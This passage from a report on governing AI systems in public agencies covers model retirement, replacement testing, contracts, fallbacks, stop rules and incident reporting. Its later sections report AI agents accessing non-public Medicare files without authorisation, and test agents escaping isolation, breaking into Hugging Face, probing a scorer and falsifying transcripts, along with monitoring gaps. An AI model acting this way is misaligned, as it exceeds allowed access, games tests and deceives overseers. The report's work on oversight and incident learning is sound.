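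Vendors can withdraw a model faster from finished products than from the API, the interface through which a customer's own software calls the model. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex on 14 October 2026 but keep it in the API. Users had about four weeks' notice, since Jin (2026) reported the plan by 17 September in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*. An agency's inventory has to record how staff reach each model, because an entry that lists only "GPT-5.5" can't show whether such an announcement affects the agency.

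Many organisations use a model through an intermediary with its own retirement timetable. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, and DigitalOcean, another hosting company, gives 14 days' notice by default. Make, which sells tools for automating office work, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using either of two retired Claude models would fail, so affected customers would have had to act even if they had never dealt with Anthropic.

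When a provider retires a model, requests for it usually return an error. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google planned instead to redirect requests for two Gemini models to newer ones from 1 December 2026, so customers' software would keep working but the answers, speed and cost would change. Redirection is convenient for a tool that drafts meeting notes. For a system whose flags affect people's income, an error would be safer, because staff notice when flags stop arriving but may not notice that a different model is producing them.

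### Testing a replacement

Suppose the hypothetical agency gets 60 days' notice, or about 43 working days, before the old version is withdrawn. It needs to switch early enough to go back if the new version performs poorly, because the old one will be unavailable after the withdrawal date.

| Working days | Step at the invented agency |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Find every use of the old model, including uses through other suppliers |
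| 6–15 | Run the new version on a fixed set of past claims and adjust the prompt |
| 16–25 | Run both versions on live claims |
| 26–28 | The owner decides |
| 29 | Switch |
| 30–43 | Keep the old version ready, and return to it if the figures get worse |

Fourteen days' notice gives the agency ten working days, which isn't enough to finish even the first two steps properly. It would have to either switch without adequate tests or use its fallback.

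TecAdmin advises searching for model names in settings files and credential stores as well as in the main code. The replacement model may also reject settings that the old one accepted. Newer Claude models, for example, return an error if the customer's software changes the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary.

The fixed test set needs claims whose correct answers the agency knows. Errors that caseworkers confirmed after a flag are the easiest to find, but the old version flagged all of them, so it would score 100% and any replacement would look worse. The agency should therefore also include errors from appeals, audits and the random sample, as well as claims that people checked before the system existed, reassessed under current law. It should hold back part of the set until the final run, because repeated changes to the prompt can improve the score on familiar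 claims without improving the system. It should also store the set on its own computers, not with the supplier.

Here are possible results for 500 claims with serious errors.

| Serious errors caught | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed claimants (100 errors) | 80 | 62 |
| Everyone else (400 errors) | 320 | 348 |
| All claimants | 400 (80%) | 410 (82%) |

The new version is slightly better overall but much worse for self-employed people, and the difference in that group is too large to attribute to chance. A manager who sees only the overall result in the bottom row would miss this and approve the switch.

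A fixed test set is less useful for estimating workload because it contains far more errors than normal claims. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost. Over ten working days, the agency would receive about 7,700 claims, of which the old version would flag 385 and the new version 570. At that rate, the new version would flag about 14,800 claims a year, and the agency would need another 1.3 caseworkers if each check takes 20 minutes.

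The claims on which the versions disagree are the most informative. If both versions flag the same 300 claims, the new version flags another 270 on its own, and checking those takes 90 of the 150 hours budgeted for an update. The checks show whether the additional flags catch errors the old version missed or just interrupt more people whose claims are correct.

The owner can't just reject the new version, because the old one will no longer be available. A reasonable decision would be to use the new version for most claimants and have caseworkers use the written rules to choose self-employed people's claims until the supplier improves it. The agency should record the decision and the dates when each version started and stopped handling claims.

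### What to put in the contract

A few contract terms would make this procedure much easier.

| Term | What the invented agency asks for |
|---|---|
| Notice | Six months before a withdrawal, and a warning before any change that could affect outputs |
| Version pinning | A dated version that the supplier leaves unchanged until its withdrawal |
| Logs | A copy of every input and output, with the version and date, in a format the agency can read without the supplier |
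| Test access | Use of the new version at least two months before the switch |
| Underlying suppliers | The names of the model and hosting companies, and notice if either changes |
| Exit help | The agency's data, prompts and documentation, plus staff time for a handover at an agreed price |

Version pinning protects customers less than it seems to. It would not have protected them from Anthropic's infrastructure bugs in 2025, and it doesn't protect them from an export order. OpenAI also reserves the right to shorten its notice for safety or compliance reasons.

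Small buyers struggle to get even these terms. An agency that pays a developer $2,500 a year can't expect the developer's lawyers to negotiate, and negotiating would cost more than the bill. If the agency buys through a software firm, that firm can't safely promise six months' notice when its own supplier promises only 60 days. Larger customers have more options. OpenAI says some may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. But Cursor, which SpaceX bought for $60 billion, had a custom contract that gave it only 76 days.

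*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that states may have formal authority over digital systems but lack the technical means to exercise it, especially in the Global South, where they often depend on infrastructure they don't control. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

The agency could negotiate jointly with others, or compare suppliers' standard terms before choosing one. It can also keep its own copies of prompts, logs and tests without anyone's permission, if the software allows it. TecAdmin suggests running an open model, one whose files anyone can download, on the customer's own server, where no supplier can retire it. The agency would then decide when to make any change, but it would also have to buy or rent the hardware and install security fixes itself. The model would still become outdated as the law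 changed.

### When many institutions rely on one model

Suppose twenty benefits agencies each face a 5% chance of a long outage each year. If they use unrelated suppliers, one agency a year is affected on average, and the chance that five or more are affected in the same year is about 0.3%. If they all use the same model, the average is still one a year, but there is a 5% chance each year that all twenty stop at the same time.

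When one of the twenty agencies stops using its AI system, it can borrow the 32 additional trained people it needs from the other 19, fewer than two from each. If all twenty stop at once, they need 640 additional people and have nobody to borrow from. A shared model can also repeat the same mistake at every agency, so if one agency wrongly treats a person as suspicious, the next may do the same.

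Sharing a model also has advantages. Twenty agencies can build one large test set, compare complaints and demand better terms from the supplier. Together they might notice a fault in a new version within days, while a single agency would need months of samples. The case for using one model is strongest when agencies actually share this work and each has a fallback that doesn't depend on that model. A regulator could ask which model underlies each high-ranking system and count how many systems use each model.

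A second supplier helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Two software firms may both rely on Claude, and two AI developers may be subject to the same government. While Fable 5 was restricted, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, as Sobhan reports. The export order covered two specific models, so in that case an older or simpler model might have been a better fallback than another developer's newest one.

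### Working without the system

The invented agency receives about 770 claims each working day. If the system stops and the agency wants people to read every claim before it pays, it needs staff who can judge claims without the system, a skill that may fade without practice. It has five. Each works seven hours a day at 20 minutes a claim, so together they clear 105. The backlog after *d* days is:

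$$\text{backlog} = (770 - 105) \times d$$

Fable 5 was unavailable for 13 weekdays, from 12 to 30 June. An outage of that length would leave the agency with about 8,600 unread claims. If the system stayed off and the five kept working at the same rate, the last person in that queue would wait another 82 working days, about four months.

The agency would need about 37 people (770 divided by 21) to keep up with new claims. That figure only suits an emergency, because it assumes they do nothing else and never take leave. Handling claims manually on a permanent basis would take about 56 people, at the usual 1,200 hours of review per person a year.

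Over 13 days, the agency receives 10,000 claims, of which about 200 contain a serious error. The table compares several ways to handle the claims under three assumptions: caseworkers recognise every error in the claims they open, a simpler model catches 55% of errors, and written rules pick out claims with an error rate of 6%, three times the average.

| Option at the invented agency | Claims waiting after 13 days | Serious errors missed, out of 200 | Preparation |
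|---|---|---|---|
| Five staff read every claim before payment | 8,600 | None in the claims they read | Regular practice for five people |
| 37 staff read every claim | None | None | A practice day each month for 32 more people, about 2,700 hours a year |
| Equally good second supplier | Few | 40 | A second contract, and tests of every update |
| Simpler model on the agency's own server | Few | 90 | Hardware, security fixes and yearly tests |
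| Reduced service: pay on time, and five staff check claims chosen by rules | None | 118 | Up-to-date rules and regular practice |

Having five staff read every claim would leave thousands of people without money in order to catch errors in about 2% of claims. The agency can look later for the 78 additional serious errors that the reduced service would miss compared with the normal system, so the reduced service would be a better choice for the first few days. For a longer outage, the simpler model would miss fewer errors, and the five staff would have ample time to check the claims it flags.

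Other institutions might need a different fallback. A hospital can't treat patients first and look for missed bleeds when the software comes back, so it may have to pay for enough radiologists to read urgent scans unaided and postpone routine ones. For people who write software, a second supplier might be enough. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) quotes a co-founder of Cursor as saying that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic. If the company's figure is right, most use of the tool would have continued after a cutoff. But a programmer can usually run the code to see whether another model's answer works, while the agency may not know for months whether an answer was right.

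The agency should spend a day testing whichever fallback it chooses, while the system still works. The five staff might find that they can open the payment history only through the supplier's software, in which case they would process no claims a day instead of 105.

### Retiring a system

Durham's police force retired its HART tool because it lacked the resources to keep refreshing the model properly. The invented agency can decide in advance what would lead it to retire its own system. Triggers could include a supplier's withdrawal notice, a change in the law, the loss of the maintenance budget, or a simpler method that performs as well on the fixed test set. Missing two planned tests in a row should also be a trigger, because the agency would no longer know whether the system works. The owner would then have to resume testing within a set time or retire the system. An emergency stop is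 a separate decision, which staff may have to make within minutes.

Before the switch-off, the analyst should look for the undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues described. Otherwise, the fraud team's spreadsheet will stop updating without explanation, or its users will treat old flags as current. Someone also has to cancel the supplier's access to claimants' data and get confirmation that the supplier has deleted its copies.

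After a model is retired, the agency may be unable to reproduce an old decision. Anthropic has committed to preserving the files of its retired models and hopes to make the models available again at some point, but customers can't use them in the meantime. If a claimant appeals two years later, the agency can't use the old model to investigate why it flagged the claim. The agency therefore needs to save the output, the version, the prompt, what the caseworker saw and the caseworker's own reasons at the time of the decision. During the Fable suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig similarly advised companies to record when access stopped and which model, if any, they used instead.

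Such records contain private information, so the agency shouldn't keep them forever. It could keep each one until the time for an appeal or audit has passed, then delete it unless a case is still open. The test results, known faults and reasons for each update usually contain no personal details, and the team that buys the next system will want them.

Retiring a system doesn't correct decisions the agency has already made with it. Suppose the agency ran three versions that produced 20,000 flags over two years, and it later learns that one version misread payslips. In five months, that version produced about 4,200 flags. If each flag's record includes the version that produced it, caseworkers can recheck those flags in about 1,400 hours. Otherwise, they have to recheck all 20,000, which takes about 6,700 hours, and the agency might be tempted to wait for people to appeal.

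Few of those affected will know that a faulty version handled their claim, so the agency should contact people who lost money and repay them without requiring an appeal. It needs to be more careful where the fault led it to overpay, because a sudden debt notice could seriously harm someone who had spent the money in good faith. It should also label or remove the faulty decisions in its data before anyone uses them to build a replacement, which might otherwise learn to misread payslips in the same way.

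## Stopping a system, reporting incidents and learning from them

The invented agency can plan its system's retirement months ahead, but incidents come without notice. Suppose the supplier releases an update on a Monday, and the system starts wrongly treating one-off payments, such as a holiday bonus, as regular income. It normally flags about 38 claims a day, about 12 of them correctly. Now it flags 98, and the additional 60 are all wrong. Suppose also that the agency still withholds payment on every flagged claim.

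Staff have to make several decisions in order, the first few without waiting to find out what went wrong. The suggested time limits below are in working days.

| Step | Decision | Who decides | Time limit | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signal arrives | Whether to treat it as an incident | Analyst or manager on duty | Same day | The message sits in an inbox that nobody watches |
| Judge severity | How much harm it could do | Chief risk officer's staff | Four hours | Staff count only the harm they already know about |
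| Contain it | Whether to restrict or stop the system | Owner, chief risk officer or manager on duty | One hour after the rating | Managers wait until they know the cause |
| Tell people | Who needs to know, and what | Chief risk officer | One day for authorities and the supplier, five for claimants | Everyone waits for the full facts |
| Correct past decisions | Which decisions to reverse or recheck | Owner, while the chief risk officer checks the list | Two days for held payments, 30 for the rest | Only people who complain get a correction |
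| Find the cause | What allowed the fault to do harm | Someone from outside the claims department | 30 days | The investigation stops at the last person who touched the system |
| Check the change | Whether the remedy works | Chief risk officer | After three months and after a year | Staff close the action as soon as they have written it down |

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Australia. The model had trouble finding the figures, then accessed non-public files without authorisation on a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

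Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent reaches non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
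| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, rate the impact "low" and take the website offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| Late September | The prime minister announces it, and OpenAI apologises |
| 6 October | OpenAI tells a parliamentary inquiry that its response was "not good enough" |
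| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review |
| By 2 December | The inquiry publishes its final report |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives two dates, 18 June in US time and 10 September in Australian time, which are about 83 days apart. For at least part of the first 54 days, nobody at OpenAI had noticed the breaches. For the last 29 days, the company knew about them but had not told the Australian government.

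Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said it had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The change seems to have had some effect. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours.

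Services Australia took more than five days to take the website offline. As far as anyone knows, the delay did no harm, but the agency couldn't have known that when the email arrived. Its "low" rating was defensible, since the prime minister later called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy, but it covered only the damage to one website. An AI agent had also done something its developer had not authorised, which mattered to every other agency with a website. The country's AI Safety Institute learned of it only after nine days. It might help to give an incident two ratings, one for the harm so far and one for what could happen if the same thing occurred elsewhere.

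First reports can also be wrong. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. But OpenAI's public statement, as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among what the model retrieved. This is a reason to report early and then correct the report, and for recipients to treat the first version as provisional.

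A written plan would not necessarily have made Services Australia faster. In a 2024 audit, the Australian National Audit Office reported that 82% of government entities said they had an incident response plan. The audit examined two agencies closely, including Services Australia, and found that neither was well placed to keep services running or recover after a major cyber incident, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

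### A stop rule agreed in advance

At the invented agency, the manager on duty on Monday evening sees 98 flags instead of 38. The head of claims suggests waiting for more data because it could be a busy day, the supplier says the update was minor, and the department is behind on its targets. Each point is reasonable, and someone could use the same points to justify waiting again on Tuesday.

A stop rule settles in advance what result will lead to what action. The agency's could have two parts.

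| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| More than 70 flags in a day | Pay all flagged claims on time until the analyst has explained the rise |
| Fewer than 20 correct flags in a batch of 100 that caseworkers have checked | Stop the system and choose claims by the written rules |

The first trigger might go off falsely on the day after a long holiday, but the response causes little disruption and protects claimants immediately. The second takes longer, because caseworkers need about two and a half days to check 100 flags, but it provides much stronger evidence. When the system's precision is its normal 32%, a batch has about a 0.3% chance of containing fewer than 20 correct flags. With 100 batches a year, the agency would have a false alarm roughly once every four years. During the bonus fault, precision falls to about 12.5%, and a batch of only claims flagged after the update has a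 98% chance of triggering the stop.

Under the first part of the rule, only the 60 people flagged on Monday would have their payments wrongly held. If the agency waited for its monthly figures, the number of people affected would be about 1,260.

The rule works better than judgement on the day mainly because the person who wants to keep the system running has to make the case. The system stops by default, and continuing requires a written exception signed by the deputy director. Without the rule, whoever wants to stop the system has to prove that something is wrong, usually with a day or two of evidence, against colleagues who would have to explain the missed targets. The engineers who opposed *Challenger*'s launch were in that position. People also choose a fairer threshold when they don't yet know whose project it will affect.

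Clinical trials use a similar method: an independent committee compares interim results with limits that the researchers set before the trial began. In its advice on attacks that use AI, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, recommends that boards agree to tolerate brief outages of internet-facing services while staff fix weaknesses. There seems to be no study of whether stop rules improve decisions about AI systems in ordinary organisations, so the case for them rests on these other fields.

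A rule can only cover failures that people have thought of. This one does not cover errors the system misses, which take months to show up in the random sample. The manager on duty should therefore remain free to stop the system even when no trigger has gone off.

### How far to go

Stopping completely is the easiest response to describe but often not the best one.

| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
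|---|---|---|
| Narrow the use | The harm comes from one use or one group of people | Nobody is sure where the fault ends |
| Return to an earlier version | An update caused the fault | The supplier has withdrawn the old version, or it doesn't fit the current form or law |
| Add human review | Reviewers can recognise the fault and have time to look for it | The extra work makes every check worse |
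| Stop | The cause is unknown, or the harm is severe or hard to reverse | The fallback is worse than the faulty system |

At the agency, adding review would mean checking 60 more flags a day. At 20 minutes each, that would take 20 hours a day, or almost three more people, to confirm that the flags are wrong. Going back to the earlier version is much more attractive if the supplier still runs it. But the agency should first save the faulty version's outputs, or it may destroy the evidence of what happened.

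Stopping the system also harms people. While running the reduced service, the agency would miss about six more serious errors each working day than it normally does, so a false alarm that stopped the system for two working days would lead to about 12 more missed errors. Staff can look for most of these later, so a fairly sensitive stopping rule makes sense here.

If a hospital's tool starts missing bleeds on images from one scanner, the hospital could send those images to a second radiologist and keep using the tool for the rest. It should stop the tool completely only if radiologists would do better alone than with the faulty tool. It can't judge that when the fault appears unless it has already measured how well they do alone.

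### Telling authorities and the people affected

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives the definition. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
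- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the deadlines run from the day the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |
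| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and a provider has to report as soon as it has established that its system probably played a part. It may send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

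The duty's start date is less clear. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed many duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to December 2027 or later. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so its date may not have moved, and a cautious supplier would assume that the deadlines already apply.

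The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and there is still no sign of a final version. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the draft's examples suggest that the Commission wants the reporting duty to be broad. In sectors that already have equivalent reporting laws, only breaches of fundamental rights would have to be reported under Article 73.

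According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider's obligations pass to the deployer if the deployer can't reach the provider, which includes getting no answer within 24 hours. An agency that expects its supplier to report an incident could therefore be responsible for the report itself by the second day.

It may also struggle to decide whether an incident is serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies judging that threshold uniformly as a key difficulty. If the invented agency were in the EU, lawyers could still be disagreeing about whether 60 late benefit payments breached fundamental rights when the 15-day reporting deadline passed, so it would be safer to send an incomplete report before then.

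Article 73 would probably not have covered the Medicare incident, because the model was an unreleased experiment. If a 15-day deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the incident by 27 August, two weeks before its email. But the deadline would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the incident, and a company that looks less hard for incidents becomes aware of fewer.

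Australia plans its own duty to report. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation itself, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), only asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, and OpenAI has said it would support a reporting duty.

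Article 73 covers reports to authorities, not to the people harmed, who need a separate and careful explanation. A 2025 breach of Manage My Health, a New Zealand patient portal, shows why, although AI did not cause it. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Manage My Health breach* (2026), the privacy commissioner found that the news took many patients entirely by surprise because they had not known they had an account. Benefit claimants may likewise not know that an AI system reads their claims, so the agency's letter should first tell them that it does, then say what went wrong, when the money will arrive and whom to call.

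### Correcting past decisions

On Tuesday morning, the agency releases all 98 payments it held on Monday, including about a dozen for claims with real errors. Checking the claims first would take about 33 hours, and the agency can recover an overpayment later.

The agency then has to find out how far back the fault goes. Suppose the supplier discovers that an update 80 working days earlier had caused the system to misread bonuses for a few claimants. That update produced five wrong flags a day, too few to set off either trigger, and affected 400 people in total. If the agency corrected only the decisions made since the alarm, it would help 60 people and miss these 400.

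These 400 people need different remedies. If caseworkers wrongly confirmed about 14% of the bad flags, as the overworked team in the earlier example did, around 56 people lost money they were entitled to and need repayment. The other 344 or so received their money late, and the agency should refund any overdraft charges or late fees they paid as a result. The agency also has to remove the wrong flags from any copies, such as the fraud team's spreadsheet, or the same people may face an investigation next year.

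All this takes staff, and setting a legal deadline doesn't provide them. An audit found that Services Australia processed only 27% of confirmed privacy breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. Searching old records can also be expensive. In October 2026, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on AI models to review about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents, Information Age reports.

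### Investigating without blame

The agency's fault may have causes beyond the obvious one, that the analyst installed the update without testing it. An investigator from outside the department might find that the supplier had called the update a minor change, that the contract required notice only for a new model, and that two caseworkers had noticed the odd flags on Monday afternoon but had nowhere to report them. Disciplining the analyst would leave all three problems in place and make the next analyst less forthcoming.

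Aviation has long investigated accidents this way. Under the international convention on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots and removes names before it shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

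That system grew out of a failure to share a warning. In December 1974, a TWA flight descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but other airlines had not heard about the incident.

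AI has little like this. OpenAI investigated its own agent's behaviour in Australia. The government carried out the rapid review of its own arrangements and published the recommendations but not the findings, so other agencies don't know what the reviewers discovered.

The inquiry's final report moves closer to aviation's approach. It recommends clear reporting deadlines and would stop regulators from penalising companies on the basis of information the companies must disclose, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise a company on other evidence. Meanwhile, the government is considering a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

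Punishing companies for incidents can conflict with learning from them, because a company that fears prosecution will ask its lawyers before it tells anyone. But there is a good argument against copying aviation's protections for reporting too closely. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, and an airline can't hide a crash. An AI developer may suffer little from an incident at another organisation and might be the only party that knows about it. It therefore makes sense to protect companies that report promptly and honestly, but a company that conceals an incident should lose that protection.

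### Learning from recorded incidents

An organisation can also learn from incidents elsewhere. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from the public, and its editors group news articles and other reports about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that automatically scans the news for incidents.

Both depend heavily on press coverage, so they mostly contain incidents that journalists could find out about and thought worth publishing. The Medicare incident took place in June but became public only in late September. DUO's risk scoring had run for about eleven years before allegations appeared in the press. If a benefits agency underpays a thousand people and no journalist finds out, the case may never appear in either.

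The counts are also hard to interpret. An increase could reflect more failures, more use of AI or more newspaper interest, and nobody knows how many systems ran without an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth et al., 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about what happened is unavoidable. The databases are therefore useful for collecting examples of what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does. The agency could search them before each yearly review and check whether incidents at similar organisations could happen with its own system.

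Recording near misses doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from them. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. Airlines had good records and strong reasons to use them, so an office that has just started to collect reports should not expect to do better.

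Carl Macrae's *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) argues that health care copied aviation's reporting systems but put too much effort into collecting reports and too little into investigating them. The invented agency could avoid this by investigating only the ten near misses a year in which luck alone prevented harm. It would still record the other 30 so that it could spot recurring problems.

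After the bonus fault, the investigator recommends adding 60 claims with one-off payments to the test that every update must pass. Three months later, the chief risk officer's staff check that the claims are in the test and that somebody has run it. Even if the system flags none of the 60 wrongly, the true error rate for such claims could still be as high as 5%, so the staff also look at recent live claims with bonuses. They repeat the check after a year because a new analyst might have removed the claims by then to make the test run faster.

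## How AI developers supervise their own models

The invented agency can test an update before relying on it, but by then the developer has usually been running the model for some time. AI companies deploy their own models to write code, carry out research and help train other models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during this internal use, so a test of the finished model just before release would come too late to catch them. Apollo looks for signs that models would secretly work against their developers, and it was preparing to do such work from inside AI companies. It therefore has an interest in the argument, but the events of 2026 support it.

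### Who can stop a model

In its technical report on an incident in July 2026, OpenAI describes who supervises its models.

| Who at OpenAI | What they go by | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff and researchers on call | Automated alerts about networks and about models' reasoning and actions | End an experiment |
| Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | Assessments of what a model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate | Make recommendations to the company's leadership |
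| Leadership | The group's recommendations, and regular reports during an incident | Accept or reject the recommendations |
| Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | The company's safety and security practices | Oversee them independently of management |

The advisory group has expertise but can only advise, and its members work for the company whose plans they assess. The board committee is less involved in the day-to-day work. Neither can help much in the first hours of an incident, when AI agents may act faster than a committee can meet, so whoever is on call has to make the first decision.

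### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents that were supposed to work separately and offline found ways to communicate and reach the internet. While looking for ways to pass the test, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets.

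OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handle the July outage don't know about the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts staff, who trace the activity to the cybersecurity test | Staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
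| 5 July | Staff investigating an outage find that someone has taken control of a shared service | OpenAI repairs the service and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI notices the break-in at Hugging Face | The agents continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity | OpenAI starts to stop the tests |
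| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | It tells Hugging Face and begins containment |

About eight weeks passed between the first observation and the day OpenAI identified its agents. In May, the people who saw the behaviour apparently did not alert those who could have acted on it. In June, on-call staff correctly worked out that agents were using a shared service to communicate, so they probably had the skill to understand the alert but lacked a clear rule about when to stop.

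OpenAI interrupted the work in early July, but it treated the problem mainly as a software weakness. It blocked the routes the agents had used and restarted testing within two days. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet. It would have been safer to ask why they kept looking for one before letting them continue.

OpenAI discovered its role in the attack with help from the victim, Hugging Face. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Similarly, when infrastructure bugs made Anthropic's models worse in 2025, outsiders noticed before the company understood the problem.

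OpenAI then moved quickly, telling Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and publishing its first public notice the next day (OpenAI, 2026). By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the activity. On 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and those derived from it. But on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which staff had since found, showing that even a leading developer can struggle to keep a complete inventory of what it is running.

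### Safeguards for customers but not for research

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not applied the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests. Its automated monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, did not cover the tests involved in the incident. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT service, models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

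The company had some reason to remove safeguards, since it wanted to measure what a model could do without them. But a model with fewer restrictions needs stronger containment and closer monitoring than the version customers use, and this one had less monitoring.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they should be good at detecting it. A new kind of misconduct would be a harder test. Earlier detection would have helped only if someone then stopped the agents. In June, the staff on call received an alert and let the agents continue.

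The most useful change may therefore be that, for the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like the invented agency's stop rule, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI also says it is writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, and building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

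The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and the agents rarely gave up. A yearly check for tasks that no model ever solves would have taken little effort, although OpenAI would still have had to decide which of them were broken and which were just hard.

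### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. It also finds that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal its answers.

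The three investigators had plenty of expertise but little time. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and had about 1,300 long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. Even if all three were there every day, each would have had to review about 72 transcripts a day to cover them all. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

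The investigators' independence was real but limited. METR took no fee, but it accepted free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments, worth an estimated $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR could say when it thought a deletion had removed something important. OpenAI also limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty. METR says that when drafting the report it took account of the risk that harsh treatment would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, which is a good reason not to depend on voluntary invitations.

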